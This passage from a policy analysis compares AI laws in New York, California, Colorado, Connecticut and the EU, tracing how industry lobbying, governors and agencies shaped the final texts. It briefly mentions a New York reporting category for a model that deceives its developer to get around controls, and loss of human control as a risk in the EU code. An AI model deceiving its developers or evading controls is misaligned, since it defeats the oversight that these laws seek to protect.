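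Both houses passed an amended version on 12 June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, on condition that legislators change it in the new year. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Gounardes introduced the agreed replacement, S 8828, in January 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

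| | As introduced, March 2025 | As passed in June and signed in December 2025 | As amended by S 8828, signed March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | The same, but with fewer small models derived from larger ones | Developers over 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Duty before release | Publish a safety protocol; no release at unreasonable risk | Publish a safety protocol; no release at unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and a report on each model |
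| Audits | Independent, yearly | None | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent; fewer kinds of incident |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | None | None |
| Maximum fines | 5% of computing costs, then 15% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who oversees it | Attorney general | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services, with the attorney general |

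New York's bill lost its audits and whistleblower protections between March and June 2025, though summaries disagree about the timing. Both were in the March bill, but neither is in the version that passed in June, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), reprinted as 6953-B. Hochul signed that version, since S 8828 lists 6953-B as the text it repeals and replaces. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) instead describes both as parts of the December law that the 2026 amendments removed.

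Legislators removed both sections before the governor had any formal say, which matters for deciding who won. They may have been anticipating her objections or responding to companies, but the successive versions of the bill don't show which. Under the final law, a large developer must describe how it uses outside assessors and report how involved they were with each new model. The law doesn't require an independent audit, and only other laws protect employees who raise concerns.

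Hochul's agreement removed the bar on release and cut the maximum fines by 90%. The June version had already replaced maximums of 5% and 15% of a developer's computing costs with flat maximums of $10 million and $30 million. This lowered the maximums for developers that had spent more than $200 million on computing and raised them for those that had spent less. The December version would have taken effect after 90 days, in March 2026, but S 8828 delayed this until January 2027.

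Sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline, much shorter than California's 15 days, but the final text (New York State Senate, 2026) narrows what developers must report. The June version covered theft or unauthorised use of a model whenever it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Most categories in the final version require death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. A company that lost its most powerful model to hackers would not have to report the theft within 72 hours unless somebody was hurt. One category requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The 72-hour deadline also applies to developers below the $500 million revenue threshold, but the law's fines for missing it apply only to larger ones.

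The new office is a clearer gain for the sponsors. Large developers must pay its running costs and file a statement naming their main owners at least every two years. The office can write rules and may consider more reporting requirements. California's law gives no similar power to the agency that runs it.

S 8828 also shows how concessions won in one state can benefit companies in another. Several exemptions that California added in September 2025 to address opponents' concerns appear almost word for word in the New York law. For example, a drop in a company's share value does not count as property damage, a false statement is not a violation if the company made it reasonably and in good faith, and a model's output is not a catastrophic risk if the same information is already public. The $500 million revenue threshold also came from California. Trade associations did not have to win these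 points again in New York, because Hochul and the legislature used California's law as their model.

### The laws against three baselines

One way to score the final laws is to judge whether each of the seven provisions in each table is easier for developers than the baseline, harder, about the same, or mixed, meaning easier in one respect and harder in another. The California baselines are the first and passed versions of SB 1047, since Newsom signed SB 53 as the legislature passed it. Incident reports are mixed in both states. SB 53 allows 15 days instead of SB 1047's 72 hours, and S 8828 narrowed New York's list of incidents, but both final laws added a 24-hour deadline for imminent danger. Whistleblower protection is also mixed compared with the first version of SB 1047, because SB 53 covers fewer employees but protects reports of danger as well as of violations. For fines, the score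 compares only the maximum amounts.

| Final law | Baseline | Easier for developers | Same or mixed | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | SB 1047 as introduced | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| California's SB 53 | SB 1047 as passed | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| California's SB 53 | No law | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Bill as introduced | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Bill as passed | 3 | 3 | 1 |
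| New York's RAISE Act | No law | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Compared with the earlier bills, developers won on most provisions in California and on most of the provisions that changed in New York. They gained nothing in either state compared with having no law. The counts weight every row equally, which understates developers' gains over the bills, because the bar on release was probably the provision that could have hurt them most. It would have required a developer to hold back a finished model or defend in court its judgement that the risk was reasonable.

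Whether companies gained or lost ground also depends on which bill counts as the first. If the starting point for California is SB 53 as introduced instead of SB 1047, companies lost ground, because a bill on whistleblowers and public computing became a law requiring safety plans, model reports and incident reports. Either starting point is defensible, since SB 1047 better reflects what safety advocates wanted and the early SB 53 better reflects what Wiener thought could pass soon after a veto.

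"No law" is a less natural baseline for New York than for California, because California's law had been in force for almost three months when Hochul signed S 8828. A developer large enough to face New York's main duties probably already had to meet nearly identical ones in California. For that developer, the New York law adds a shorter reporting deadline, the ownership statement, the fee, a higher maximum fine for repeat violations and the risk of further rules. The extra cost should be small unless the new office writes demanding rules. Developers could still escape the duties in both states if Congress overrode state AI laws.

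### Did the companies write these laws?

Some of the evidence suggests that companies wrote the California and New York laws. The main duty in both is to publish a safety plan, and the leading developers already had one. S 8828 states that the major developers had adopted and published such frameworks voluntarily "as an industry best practice". Companies choose their own risk thresholds and safeguards, and a developer that already publishes a technical report with each model can use it to meet the reporting duty. Laws that require what companies already do are close to what Dickinson expected large companies to seek.

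But Dickinson also expected rules that would weigh on smaller rivals, and these laws weigh mainly on large firms because revenue thresholds spare smaller developers most of the duties. California's threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million in the same set of cuts made in response to the opposition. Under SB 1047, a start-up with little revenue but a very expensive model would have faced the full set of obligations. The laws are closer to Stigler's example of oil quotas, which favoured the smallest refiners, than to his example of airlines. Incumbents may still benefit if customers come to treat a published safety plan as a sign of quality, but neither law requires a new company below the threshold to produce one.

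Most of the people on record as starting or changing these bills did not work for AI companies. Wiener wrote both California bills with the backing of safety and economic justice groups, and the Assembly's privacy committee twice added audit requirements. Gounardes and Bores sponsored the New York bill. Trade associations such as TechNet, whose members include Google, Meta and OpenAI, opposed SB 53 or demanded changes until days before it passed.

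Companies and their associations had most influence over what legislators removed from the bills. The evidence is strongest for two rounds of cuts in California, one in August 2024 after Anthropic's letter and one in September 2025, when the committee cited the opposition's concerns. It is weaker for Newsom's veto, because members of Congress also opposed the bill. It is also weaker for Hochul's demand for amendments, because she objected to vague drafting and her solution was to use another state's law. The texts contain no explanation for the cuts in New York between March and June 2025.

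Governors were at least as important as companies. Newsom's veto ended the bar on release in California, and Hochul's conditions ended it in New York. In both states, sponsors won the vote in the legislature but had to settle for what the governor would sign. On some points, the California veto gave companies little extra time, because SB 1047's audits and largest fines would have begun in January 2026, the month SB 53 took effect. Developers mainly gained a lighter law. Baumgartner and colleagues found that support from senior officials was more consistently linked to winning than money was. The California and New York cases fit that finding, though two governors are a small sample.

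On balance, the companies that wanted no law lost, and those that opposed specific obligations mostly won. This is at most a weak form of capture if the laws make the public safer than no law would, and they probably do, a little. Anthropic pointed out in 2024 that some developers had no safety policy, others had vague ones, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its own. In California, a large developer now risks a fine for any of these.

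New York's new office could still tighten the law by requiring more information from developers. It will decide whether to do so in a rulemaking, where businesses tend to do best when nobody opposes them, so the outcome may depend on whether the groups that backed the RAISE Act stay involved.

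## Rules on automated decisions in Colorado, Connecticut and California

The safety laws in California and New York apply to a handful of frontier developers. Rules on automated decisions reach many more companies, because employers, lenders, landlords and hospitals all use software that scores or ranks people. Recent fights over these rules in three states seem to have ended very differently. Colorado repealed the country's first broad law of this kind before it took effect and replaced it with a lighter one. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI bill that a technology trade association had asked him to veto. California's privacy agency adopted rules that cover fewer uses of software than Colorado's new law does.

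### Colorado's first law

Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in May 2024, covered AI systems that made "consequential decisions" about people, or were a substantial factor in them, in areas including jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. It applied to developers, who build or sell such systems, and to deployers, who use them. According to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), their central duty was to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". A court would presume that a deployer had taken reasonable care if it ran a risk-management programme, assessed the system's impact and reviewed it every year. The deployer also had to notify people, let them correct their data and let them appeal against a bad result.

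Colorado legislators passed the AI bill 28 days after its introduction. The Consumer Technology Association and some technology companies urged Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). Polis signed it on 17 May but wrote to legislators about his worries for the state's technology industry, The Colorado Sun (2024) reported. In the same letter, he asked Congress to preempt state rules like this one, according to the R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates*.

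Four weeks later the State of Colorado (2024) published an open letter from Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Senator Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored the bill. They promised to revise the law before it took effect, because many "home grown businesses" had told them it could be too expensive to comply with. The letter listed four specific changes:

- limit the law to the riskiest systems;
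- regulate developers instead of the smaller companies that use their software;
- replace advance disclosure with investigations by the attorney general after the fact;
- have consumers appeal to the attorney general.

Colorado's 2026 law made only the first change, and only in part. Deployers still have more duties than developers, disclosure is the core of the law, and people who lose out can ask the company itself for a human review. The letter also didn't mention the duty of care, the most important thing legislators later removed. So neither the governor's wishes in 2024 nor those of the businesses he had heard from can fully explain the final text.

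### Delay, a working group and a lawsuit

Polis and his allies needed almost two years to get their revision. In December 2024 BSA, a trade association for software companies, produced a marked-up copy of the act, BSA's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), which is on the legislature's website. In May 2025 Polis, Weiser, three of the state's members of Congress and the mayor of Denver asked legislators to postpone the law until January 2027, but they did not. A replacement bill, SB 25-318, also failed. Polis then called a special session in August, where several competing bills failed and legislators agreed only to move the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

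The legislature therefore twice resisted the governor, the attorney general and the technology industry. This is evidence against the idea that companies always get their way, though each delay also spared them the cost of complying.

In October 2025 Polis set up a working group of industry representatives and experts on civil rights and privacy. The group met out of public view, according to the law firm Clark Hill's *Colorado Working Group Agree on Fix for Controversial Colorado AI Act* (2026). On 17 March 2026 it published a unanimous proposal that dropped the audit requirements and concentrated on telling people when software had helped make a decision about them. Brianna Titone, a state representative who had sponsored the 2024 law, said in StateScoop's *Colorado releases new AI Policy framework aimed revising the state’s 2024 law* that no legislators had taken part and that many members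 had voted "yes with caveats".

On 9 April the frontier developer xAI, owned by Elon Musk, sued Weiser in federal court. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argued that the 2024 law violated the company's freedom of speech by forcing it to change what its chatbot, Grok, tells people. The law exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination, and xAI called this exemption state-imposed ideology. It also argued that the law was too vague and regulated business outside Colorado. The complaint quoted Polis's and Weiser's own criticisms of the law, including Weiser's remark that it was "really problematic".

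The Justice Department (2026) intervened on xAI's side on 24 April, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. On the same day the parties asked the court to pause the case because legislators might soon replace the law. A magistrate judge agreed three days later and temporarily barred Weiser from enforcing the law. Both sides had agreed to this bar, which some commentators called an injunction, and the court has not ruled on xAI's arguments.

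The bill to replace the law, SB 26-189, appeared on 1 May, less than two weeks before the end of the session. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May. The bill delayed the start date a second time, to 1 January 2027.

### What Colorado removed, kept and added

The table compares the 2024 law with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the text that Polis signed. It also draws on comparisons by two law firms, Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) and Seyfarth Shaw's *Colorado's AI Reset* (Priebe and Riley, 2026). *Colorado's AI Reset* also discusses the causes of the repeal.

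| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) | Change for companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care against algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | None; existing discrimination law applies | Lighter |
| Risk programme and impact assessments | Deployers | None | Lighter |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None | Lighter |
| Notice that software will help decide | Yes | Yes, but a prominent public notice is enough | Slightly lighter |
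| Explanation after an adverse decision | Yes | Yes, in plain language within 30 days | Similar |
| Correction of personal data | Yes | Only after an adverse decision | Slightly lighter |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable, by a trained person who can overrule the software | Mixed |
| Liability for discrimination | Joint, so one company might have to pay for all | Divided by fault | Mixed |
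| Time to fix a violation before a penalty | None | 60 days for most violations, until 2030 | Lighter |
| Firms with fewer than 50 employees | Exempt | Covered | Stricter |
| Banks | Exempt if regulators already supervise their use of AI | Covered | Stricter |
| Health-care providers | Narrower exemption | Mostly exempt, except when hiring | Lighter |

Seven of the twelve provisions became lighter and two became stricter. Companies gained more than this count suggests, because the first two rows held most of the 2024 law's costs. Under that law, a lender that used software to screen applicants would have had to look for bias, document what it found and act on it. Under the new law, the lender has to tell applicants about the software and give rejected ones an explanation and a chance of review. It can still lose a discrimination case, but only if someone notices the discrimination. *Colorado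 Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy group EPIC (2026), adds that many of the industries most likely to use such software are exempt.

Companies are still worse off than they would be with no law. SB 24-205 never took effect, so they are going from no state duties of this kind to several, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The same legislature passed HB 26-1263, which requires chatbot operators to estimate users' ages and prepare for conversations about suicide.

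Developers of general AI models did best. xAI had complained that Grok counted as a high-risk system because recruiters and mortgage brokers use it in their work. The 2026 law excludes a chatbot if its developer does not market it for consequential decisions and its terms of use forbid using it for them. xAI can therefore probably keep Grok outside the law, but only if it does not sell Grok for screening job applicants. Developers have to give their customers documents only if they sold or marketed a tool for consequential decisions.

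Most of the remaining duties fall on deployers, including small employers and banks that the 2024 law had spared. Insurers kept an exemption they already had, and legal services, which the 2024 law covered, are no longer covered. SB 26-189 also voids contracts in which a developer makes its customers cover the cost of the developer's own discrimination. That should help small customers who cannot negotiate with a large supplier. This mixed result is hard to call a victory for "industry", and the biggest companies' gains came partly at the expense of smaller businesses.

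### Who brought about the repeal

The timing limits how much xAI's lawsuit can have changed, because the main cuts were already in writing when xAI sued. The working group had published its proposal 23 days earlier, and Shook, Hardy & Bacon write that the legislature adopted it "nearly verbatim". The last-minute rush is not good evidence that the lawsuit had an effect either. Titone told Bloomberg Government (*Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026) that waiting until the end of the session was "par for the course", and legislators had passed the 2024 law the same way.

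The lawsuit could still have made the bill more likely to pass. Legislators had already failed twice to agree on a replacement. Before the court's order, consumer groups could have refused a weak bill and let the stricter law take effect on 30 June. After the order, refusing would have left them with a law that nobody could enforce, because only the attorney general had that power, so they had a strong reason to settle. But the working group had reached its agreement before the order, and the wide margins in both chambers suggest that the bill would probably have passed anyway.

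An earlier federal step may have had more influence. In December 2025, while the working group was meeting, the president issued an executive order that criticised Colorado's law by name and told officials to challenge state AI laws in court. Priebe and Riley observe that SB 26-189 removed the provisions the order attacked most directly. But they conclude that business pressure and the working group caused most of the substantive changes, and that federal pressure mainly affected the speed. That seems right, since Polis had promised 18 months before the order to revise the law. The order may still have weakened the consumer advocates' position inside the group, but the group was closed, so there is little public evidence of how its members bargained.

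It is harder to separate the governor's influence from that of business. Polis cited businesses' complaints in June 2024, and companies had lobbied him before he signed the bill. But he also seems to have disliked state AI laws in general. EPIC notes that in 2025 he publicly supported the ten-year federal ban on such laws, which Weiser and 39 other attorneys general opposed. If Polis already agreed with the companies, their lobbying may have had little effect on him. It probably mattered more in the working group, where industry had seats and could trade one provision for another.

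The record is consistent with Governor Polis keeping the law open to change and business shaping much of the final version. Without him, the companies would have had to persuade a legislature that had just passed the law to repeal it, and their specific objections gave him more to act on. Consumer advocates also influenced the result, since the final law keeps the notices and human review by companies that the 2024 letter had proposed to weaken. Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, came to regard the first as too ambitious. He told CBS News, in *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), that he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of my time".

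xAI's clearest gain is the pause in enforcement, which covers the replacement law too. The order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), bars Weiser from pursuing any violation that happens up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. xAI has until 28 days after the state finishes its rules to make that request. Those rules are not due until 1 January 2027, the day the law starts, so SB 26-189 will probably take effect before anybody can enforce it. The wording of the order protects every company, not only xAI.

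### The rules under the new law

SB 26-189 left several important details to the attorney general, including what it means for software to "materially influence" a decision. Under the statute, software does this if it is a more than trivial factor that affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. A narrow interpretation would exempt many companies, and a broad one would cover ordinary office software.

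Weiser's office published draft rules on 11 August 2026. The draft extended duties to "midstream" developers and set detailed standards for human review, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). After a first round of comments, the office issued a revised draft on 6 October. The US Chamber of Commerce credited the office with several "constructive revisions" in response to the September comments (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

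This is only modest evidence that business comments changed the rules, because a lobbyist asking an official for more concessions has reason to praise earlier ones, and others may have requested the same revisions. The Chamber did not get its main request, which was for the duties to start at least 12 months after the final rules, or else in stages. Weiser's office kept the January date and said only that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. The Chamber objected that such a promise does not bind the office later.

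Banks and technology companies pressed for changes at the hearing on 26 October, but EPIC and two other consumer groups filed comments the same day asking for stronger rules. The studies of federal rulemaking found that comments mostly changed details and that business did best when nobody opposed it. These findings suggest that companies in Colorado will get clearer definitions and a few exemptions, but not another rewrite.

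At least one change seems to have already gone against business during the two weeks in which the bill went through the legislature. The summary of the bill as introduced, in the Colorado General Assembly's *SB26-189* (2026), gives companies 60 days to fix a violation and mentions no end date. In the signed law, that right expires in 2030.

### Connecticut's signed bill

Of the three states, Connecticut offers the strongest evidence that industry does not always win. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association for technology companies, opposed SB 5 at a committee hearing on 4 March 2026. On 7 May it wrote to Democratic Governor Ned Lamont asking for a veto. Lamont signed the bill anyway, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) counts it among a "run of setbacks" for the industry.

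CCIA clearly lost the fight over whether Connecticut would have a law, but it may still have won a weaker one. A trade association can win many amendments and still ask for a veto, since it risks little by asking. Several trade associations were still listed as opponents of California's SB 53 after legislators had cut its audits. If the sponsors of Connecticut's SB 5 made similar cuts between March and May, the signed law would be better for CCIA than the first draft, though still worse than no law.

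CCIA said it wanted a veto because SB 5 would create "a fragmented regulatory environment". No amendment could have met that objection, because it applies to any state law that differs from those of other states. The veto request therefore doesn't show how much the bill would have cost CCIA's members or which clauses they objected to most. CCIA's written comments from the March hearing are more useful, because a researcher could compare each request in them with the version the committee received and the version Lamont signed, and count the requests that legislators granted.

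Such a comparison would test whether the signed bill was a defeat for the industry, which the signature alone cannot show. It would not show who caused each change, since Lamont and Connecticut's employers and insurers had preferences too.

### California's narrow threshold

California's rules came from an agency, so they did not need a governor's signature. The California Consumer Privacy Act said little about automated decisions and left the details to the state's privacy agency. The agency finished its regulations in 2025, and the parts on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's law.

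The California rules apply only where technology "substantially replaces" human decision-making, while Colorado's also apply where it materially influences the decision. *A view from DC*, by Zweifel-Keegan (2026) for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls the thresholds "vastly different". Suppose an employer's software ranks 200 job applicants, and a manager reads the top 20 applications carefully and picks one. In Colorado, the ranking clearly affects the outcome for the other 180, so the employer has to notify the applicants and explain the decision to those it rejects. In California, the employer could argue that the manager made the decision, and would probably have a good case.

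The law firm DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) lists other differences:

| | Colorado's SB 26-189 | California's regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the software | Materially influences the decision | Substantially replaces human decision-making |
| Insurance and essential government services | Covered | Not covered |
| Developers | Must give deployers documentation | No comparable duties |
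| Right to refuse an automated decision | No | Yes, unless the company offers an appeal to a person |
| Human review after an adverse decision | Yes, if commercially reasonable | One way for a company to avoid offering the right to refuse |

Colorado ended up with broader rules than California, despite its well-known retreat. Only the right to refuse an automated decision is clearly stronger in California, and a company can avoid it by offering an appeal. California's rules are also lighter for an AI developer that sells hiring software, because they impose no documentation duties on it.

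It is unclear from the final California text whether companies won this narrow threshold or the agency wanted it from the start. Others besides technology companies had reason to prefer it. Officials may have worried about exceeding their powers under a privacy law, and any employer that uses software to shortlist applicants would save money. The best evidence would be a change in the threshold between two drafts, together with comments requesting it and the agency's explanation. California agencies must publish that explanation, called a final statement of reasons, and respond in it to objections and recommendations.

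The agency's cost estimates could also help, but a narrower threshold lowers them automatically because fewer companies have to comply. A lower estimate therefore shows how much the companies saved, not that their complaints about cost persuaded the agency. An official statement that the agency changed the threshold to reduce the cost would be much stronger evidence, especially if it cited particular comments.

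### The same concession in three forms

A company can gain the same relief from a repeal, an amendment or a change to a draft rule. Suppose again that a rule starts at 10 on a scale of strictness and ends at 4. In one state, legislators enact the rule at 10 and replace it with a version at 4 two years later. In another, they cut the bill to 4 in committee and the governor signs it over the industry's objections. In a third, an agency publishes a draft at 10 and adopts a final rule at 4. If companies caused these changes, they weakened the rule by the same amount each time. But newspapers would probably report a retreat in the first state, a defeat for the industry in the second and a new consumer protection in the third.

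Colorado's concessions are easy to see because the strict version became law first. If Polis had vetoed SB 24-205 in 2024 and signed SB 26-189 as Colorado's first AI law, many people would have said the state was defying the technology industry and the White House, even though companies would have the same duties. The order does affect costs, since some companies prepared for the 2024 law and may have spent money on assessments they no longer need.

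Because some industry wins are more visible than others, a count of them could be too high or too low. Counting repeals would include Colorado but miss any concessions in the other two states, while counting signed laws would make Connecticut one loss for the industry and Colorado two. Comparing each first draft with the final text avoids both mistakes, but in Colorado the result depends on which text is treated as the first draft. Companies won most of what they could have hoped for relative to SB 24-205. The legislature hardly changed the working group's proposal, so a comparison starting there would show almost no industry gains, because the bargaining had already happened in private.

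## The EU AI Act and its 2026 amendment

Legislators and companies have fought over the EU's AI Act in three rounds since 2023. The first round settled whether general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, would face binding rules. In the second, experts wrote a code of practice explaining those rules in detail. In the third, legislators amended the Act before most of it had taken effect. Industry gained the most in the third round, mainly on rules that burden companies other than frontier developers.

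### The fight over self-regulation in 2023

The Commission's first draft of the Act, in April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. American companies tried to keep it that way. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials, in a paper that TIME later published, that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. But in June 2023 Parliament voted to impose duties on the developers of all "foundation models", then the usual term for large models that other products build on.

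In November 2023, during the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for models. Parliament's negotiators cut a meeting short in protest. The three governments then circulated a joint paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, initially without sanctions. They argued that the law should regulate uses of AI instead of the technology itself.

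France and Germany each had a start-up to protect. Mistral, a Paris company founded that spring, had a former French digital minister, Cédric O, as an adviser and shareholder. Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, had just raised money from large German companies. Both lobbied against rules for models. Neither was an incumbent, although Google, Microsoft and OpenAI would also have benefited from exempting models from the rules. In February 2024, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a small investment in the company, and some members of Parliament asked whether Mistral had also been lobbying on Microsoft's behalf. The timing is weak evidence of that, since Mistral had its own reasons to oppose the rules.

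Parliament refused to leave models out, and negotiators reached a deal in December 2023.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All foundation models | All, through codes of conduct | All general-purpose models, with extra duties for the largest |
| Information | Instructions for companies that build on the model; summary of copyrighted training data | "Model cards" describing each model | Technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model; copyright policy; public summary of training data |
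| Risk | Assess and reduce risks, with independent experts involved | No separate duty | Largest models only: test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect it from theft |
| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Act presumes that a model belongs in its top tier, "systemic risk", if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. That is a tenth of the threshold California and New York later chose. When negotiators chose the EU threshold, GPT-4 was one of very few models above it, and Mistral's were below it. Free, open models are also exempt from some of the documentation duties unless they are in the top tier.

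The Act left model developers worse off than the 2021 draft would have, because the draft gave them no duties and the Act imposes several, with fines. They still did much better than they would have under Parliament's text, since most of them escaped the risk duties and the Act doesn't require independent experts to take part in testing. The governments that wanted self-regulation did not get it, but the Act lets developers show that they comply by following a code of practice.

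### The Code of Practice

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the code, and about 1,000 companies, researchers and campaign groups took part. The experts published drafts in November and December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of top-tier models.

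Two changes during drafting favoured companies. Early drafts included large-scale discrimination among the risks that a developer always had to assess. The March draft made this optional, and several legislators who had negotiated the Act protested. The final code names four risks that every developer in the top tier must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also requires developers to look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but gives them more discretion over which ones matter. An earlier draft also required companies to publish a summary of their copyright policy, which the final code only encourages.

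The European code still requires a developer in the top tier to have independent evaluators examine its model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for suitable evaluators and found none. California's legislators had cut outside audits from SB 1047's successor, so on this point the European code is stricter than the California law. But the code is voluntary, and its exceptions could turn out to be wide.

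Campaign groups complained that model developers got separate workshops with the drafters while everyone else had to make do with large online meetings. Organisations representing authors, musicians and other rights holders said that the copyright chapter failed to protect them. Companies disagreed among themselves:

- OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral all signed. Google said it still worried that the Act and the code would slow down AI in Europe.
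- xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the rest harmful to innovation.
- Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Meta still has to obey the Act, but it must find its own way to prove that it does. Its refusal to sign the code is poor evidence that the code was strict, for the same reason that a request for a veto is poor evidence that a bill is strict. The signatures are a little more informative, because companies that sign give the Commission a specific list of promises to check. The signatures suggest that most frontier developers could accept the final text, perhaps because the safety chapter resembles the safety plans they had already published.

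### The Commission's proposal and industry's requests

The third round was mainly about "high-risk" systems. The Act puts AI in this category if it has a sensitive use, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, or if it is a safety component in a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift, toy or medical device. Makers of these systems must manage risks, check data quality, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for sensitive uses and a year later for AI in products.

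On 19 November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed to postpone some of the AI Act's rules and loosen several others. A public call for evidence had closed five weeks earlier with 513 responses. The Commission estimated that the changes would save businesses, governments and the public €297 million to €433 million. It did not carry out an impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical and saw no policy options to compare. This makes the proposal harder to judge, since an assessment might have shown how long a delay companies needed.

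The proposal was part of a larger package that would also change the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared eight changes in the package with industry's requests, which they took from consultation responses, letters to governments and papers in Germany's lobbying register. The table adds a judgement of how well each request fits the Commission's text.

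| Proposed change | Law | Closest request quoted | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data stops counting as personal for a company that cannot identify the person | GDPR | DigitalEurope, for data with the names replaced by codes | Close |
| Companies may refuse people who "abuse" the right to see their data | GDPR | Google, for requests that take disproportionate effort | Loose |
| Companies may train AI on personal data without asking for consent | GDPR | CCIA and DigitalEurope | Close |
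| More decisions may be fully automated | GDPR | Insurance Europe | Fairly close, but from insurers |
| Most cookie rules move into the GDPR, with more exemptions | ePrivacy Directive | Google and Microsoft | Close |
| Companies need not register systems that they judge not to be high-risk | AI Act | Dot Europe | Nearly identical |
| High-risk duties wait for technical standards | AI Act | CCIA and DigitalEurope | Close |
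| Any developer or user of AI may process sensitive data to correct bias | AI Act | Google and the Information Technology Industry Council | Nearly identical |

The two groups give no overall score. They attribute seven of the changes mainly to technology companies and the change on automated decisions mainly to insurers. Six of the seven attributions to technology companies fit well. The exception is the right of access, where Google asked for an exemption based on the effort involved and the Commission proposed one based on the person's motives. The groups report that the German government had lobbied for the Commission's version, though they think technology companies were behind it.

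The method starts from the Commission's proposals and looks for matching requests, so it cannot count the requests that the Commission turned down. The paper quotes at least two of these. Meta wanted the EU to pause implementation and enforcement of the whole Act, but the Commission proposed delaying only parts of it. DigitalEurope wanted to abolish the registration of AI systems and the databases, but the Commission proposed exempting one group of systems. A fairer test would list every request in the companies' papers and then check how many the Commission granted.

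### What legislators did with the proposal

The Commission's proposal had to pass Parliament and the Council under the ordinary legislative procedure. Of the 27 member governments, 21 sent written comments on a single draft (Council of the European Union, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on 13 March 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), and Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March. Negotiators reached a deal early on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), appeared on 24 July and entered into force three days later, less than a week before the first high-risk duties would have started.

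The next table compares the law with the original Act and the proposal. The proposal's start dates come from Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission proposes expansion of AI regulatory sandboxes and real world testing*.

| | AI Act, 2024 | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties, sensitive uses | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after the Commission confirms that support such as standards is ready; 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
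| High-risk duties, products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after the same confirmation; 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Staff training in AI ("AI literacy") | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Commission and governments encourage companies to provide it | Companies must take measures to support it, but need not guarantee any level |
| Registering systems that a company judges not to be high-risk | Required | Not required | Required, with a shorter form |
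| Using sensitive data to correct bias | Developers of high-risk systems only | All developers and users of AI, where necessary | The same, where strictly necessary |
| AI in machinery | Under the AI Act | Under the AI Act | Moved to the machinery law |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 6 more months | 4 more months |
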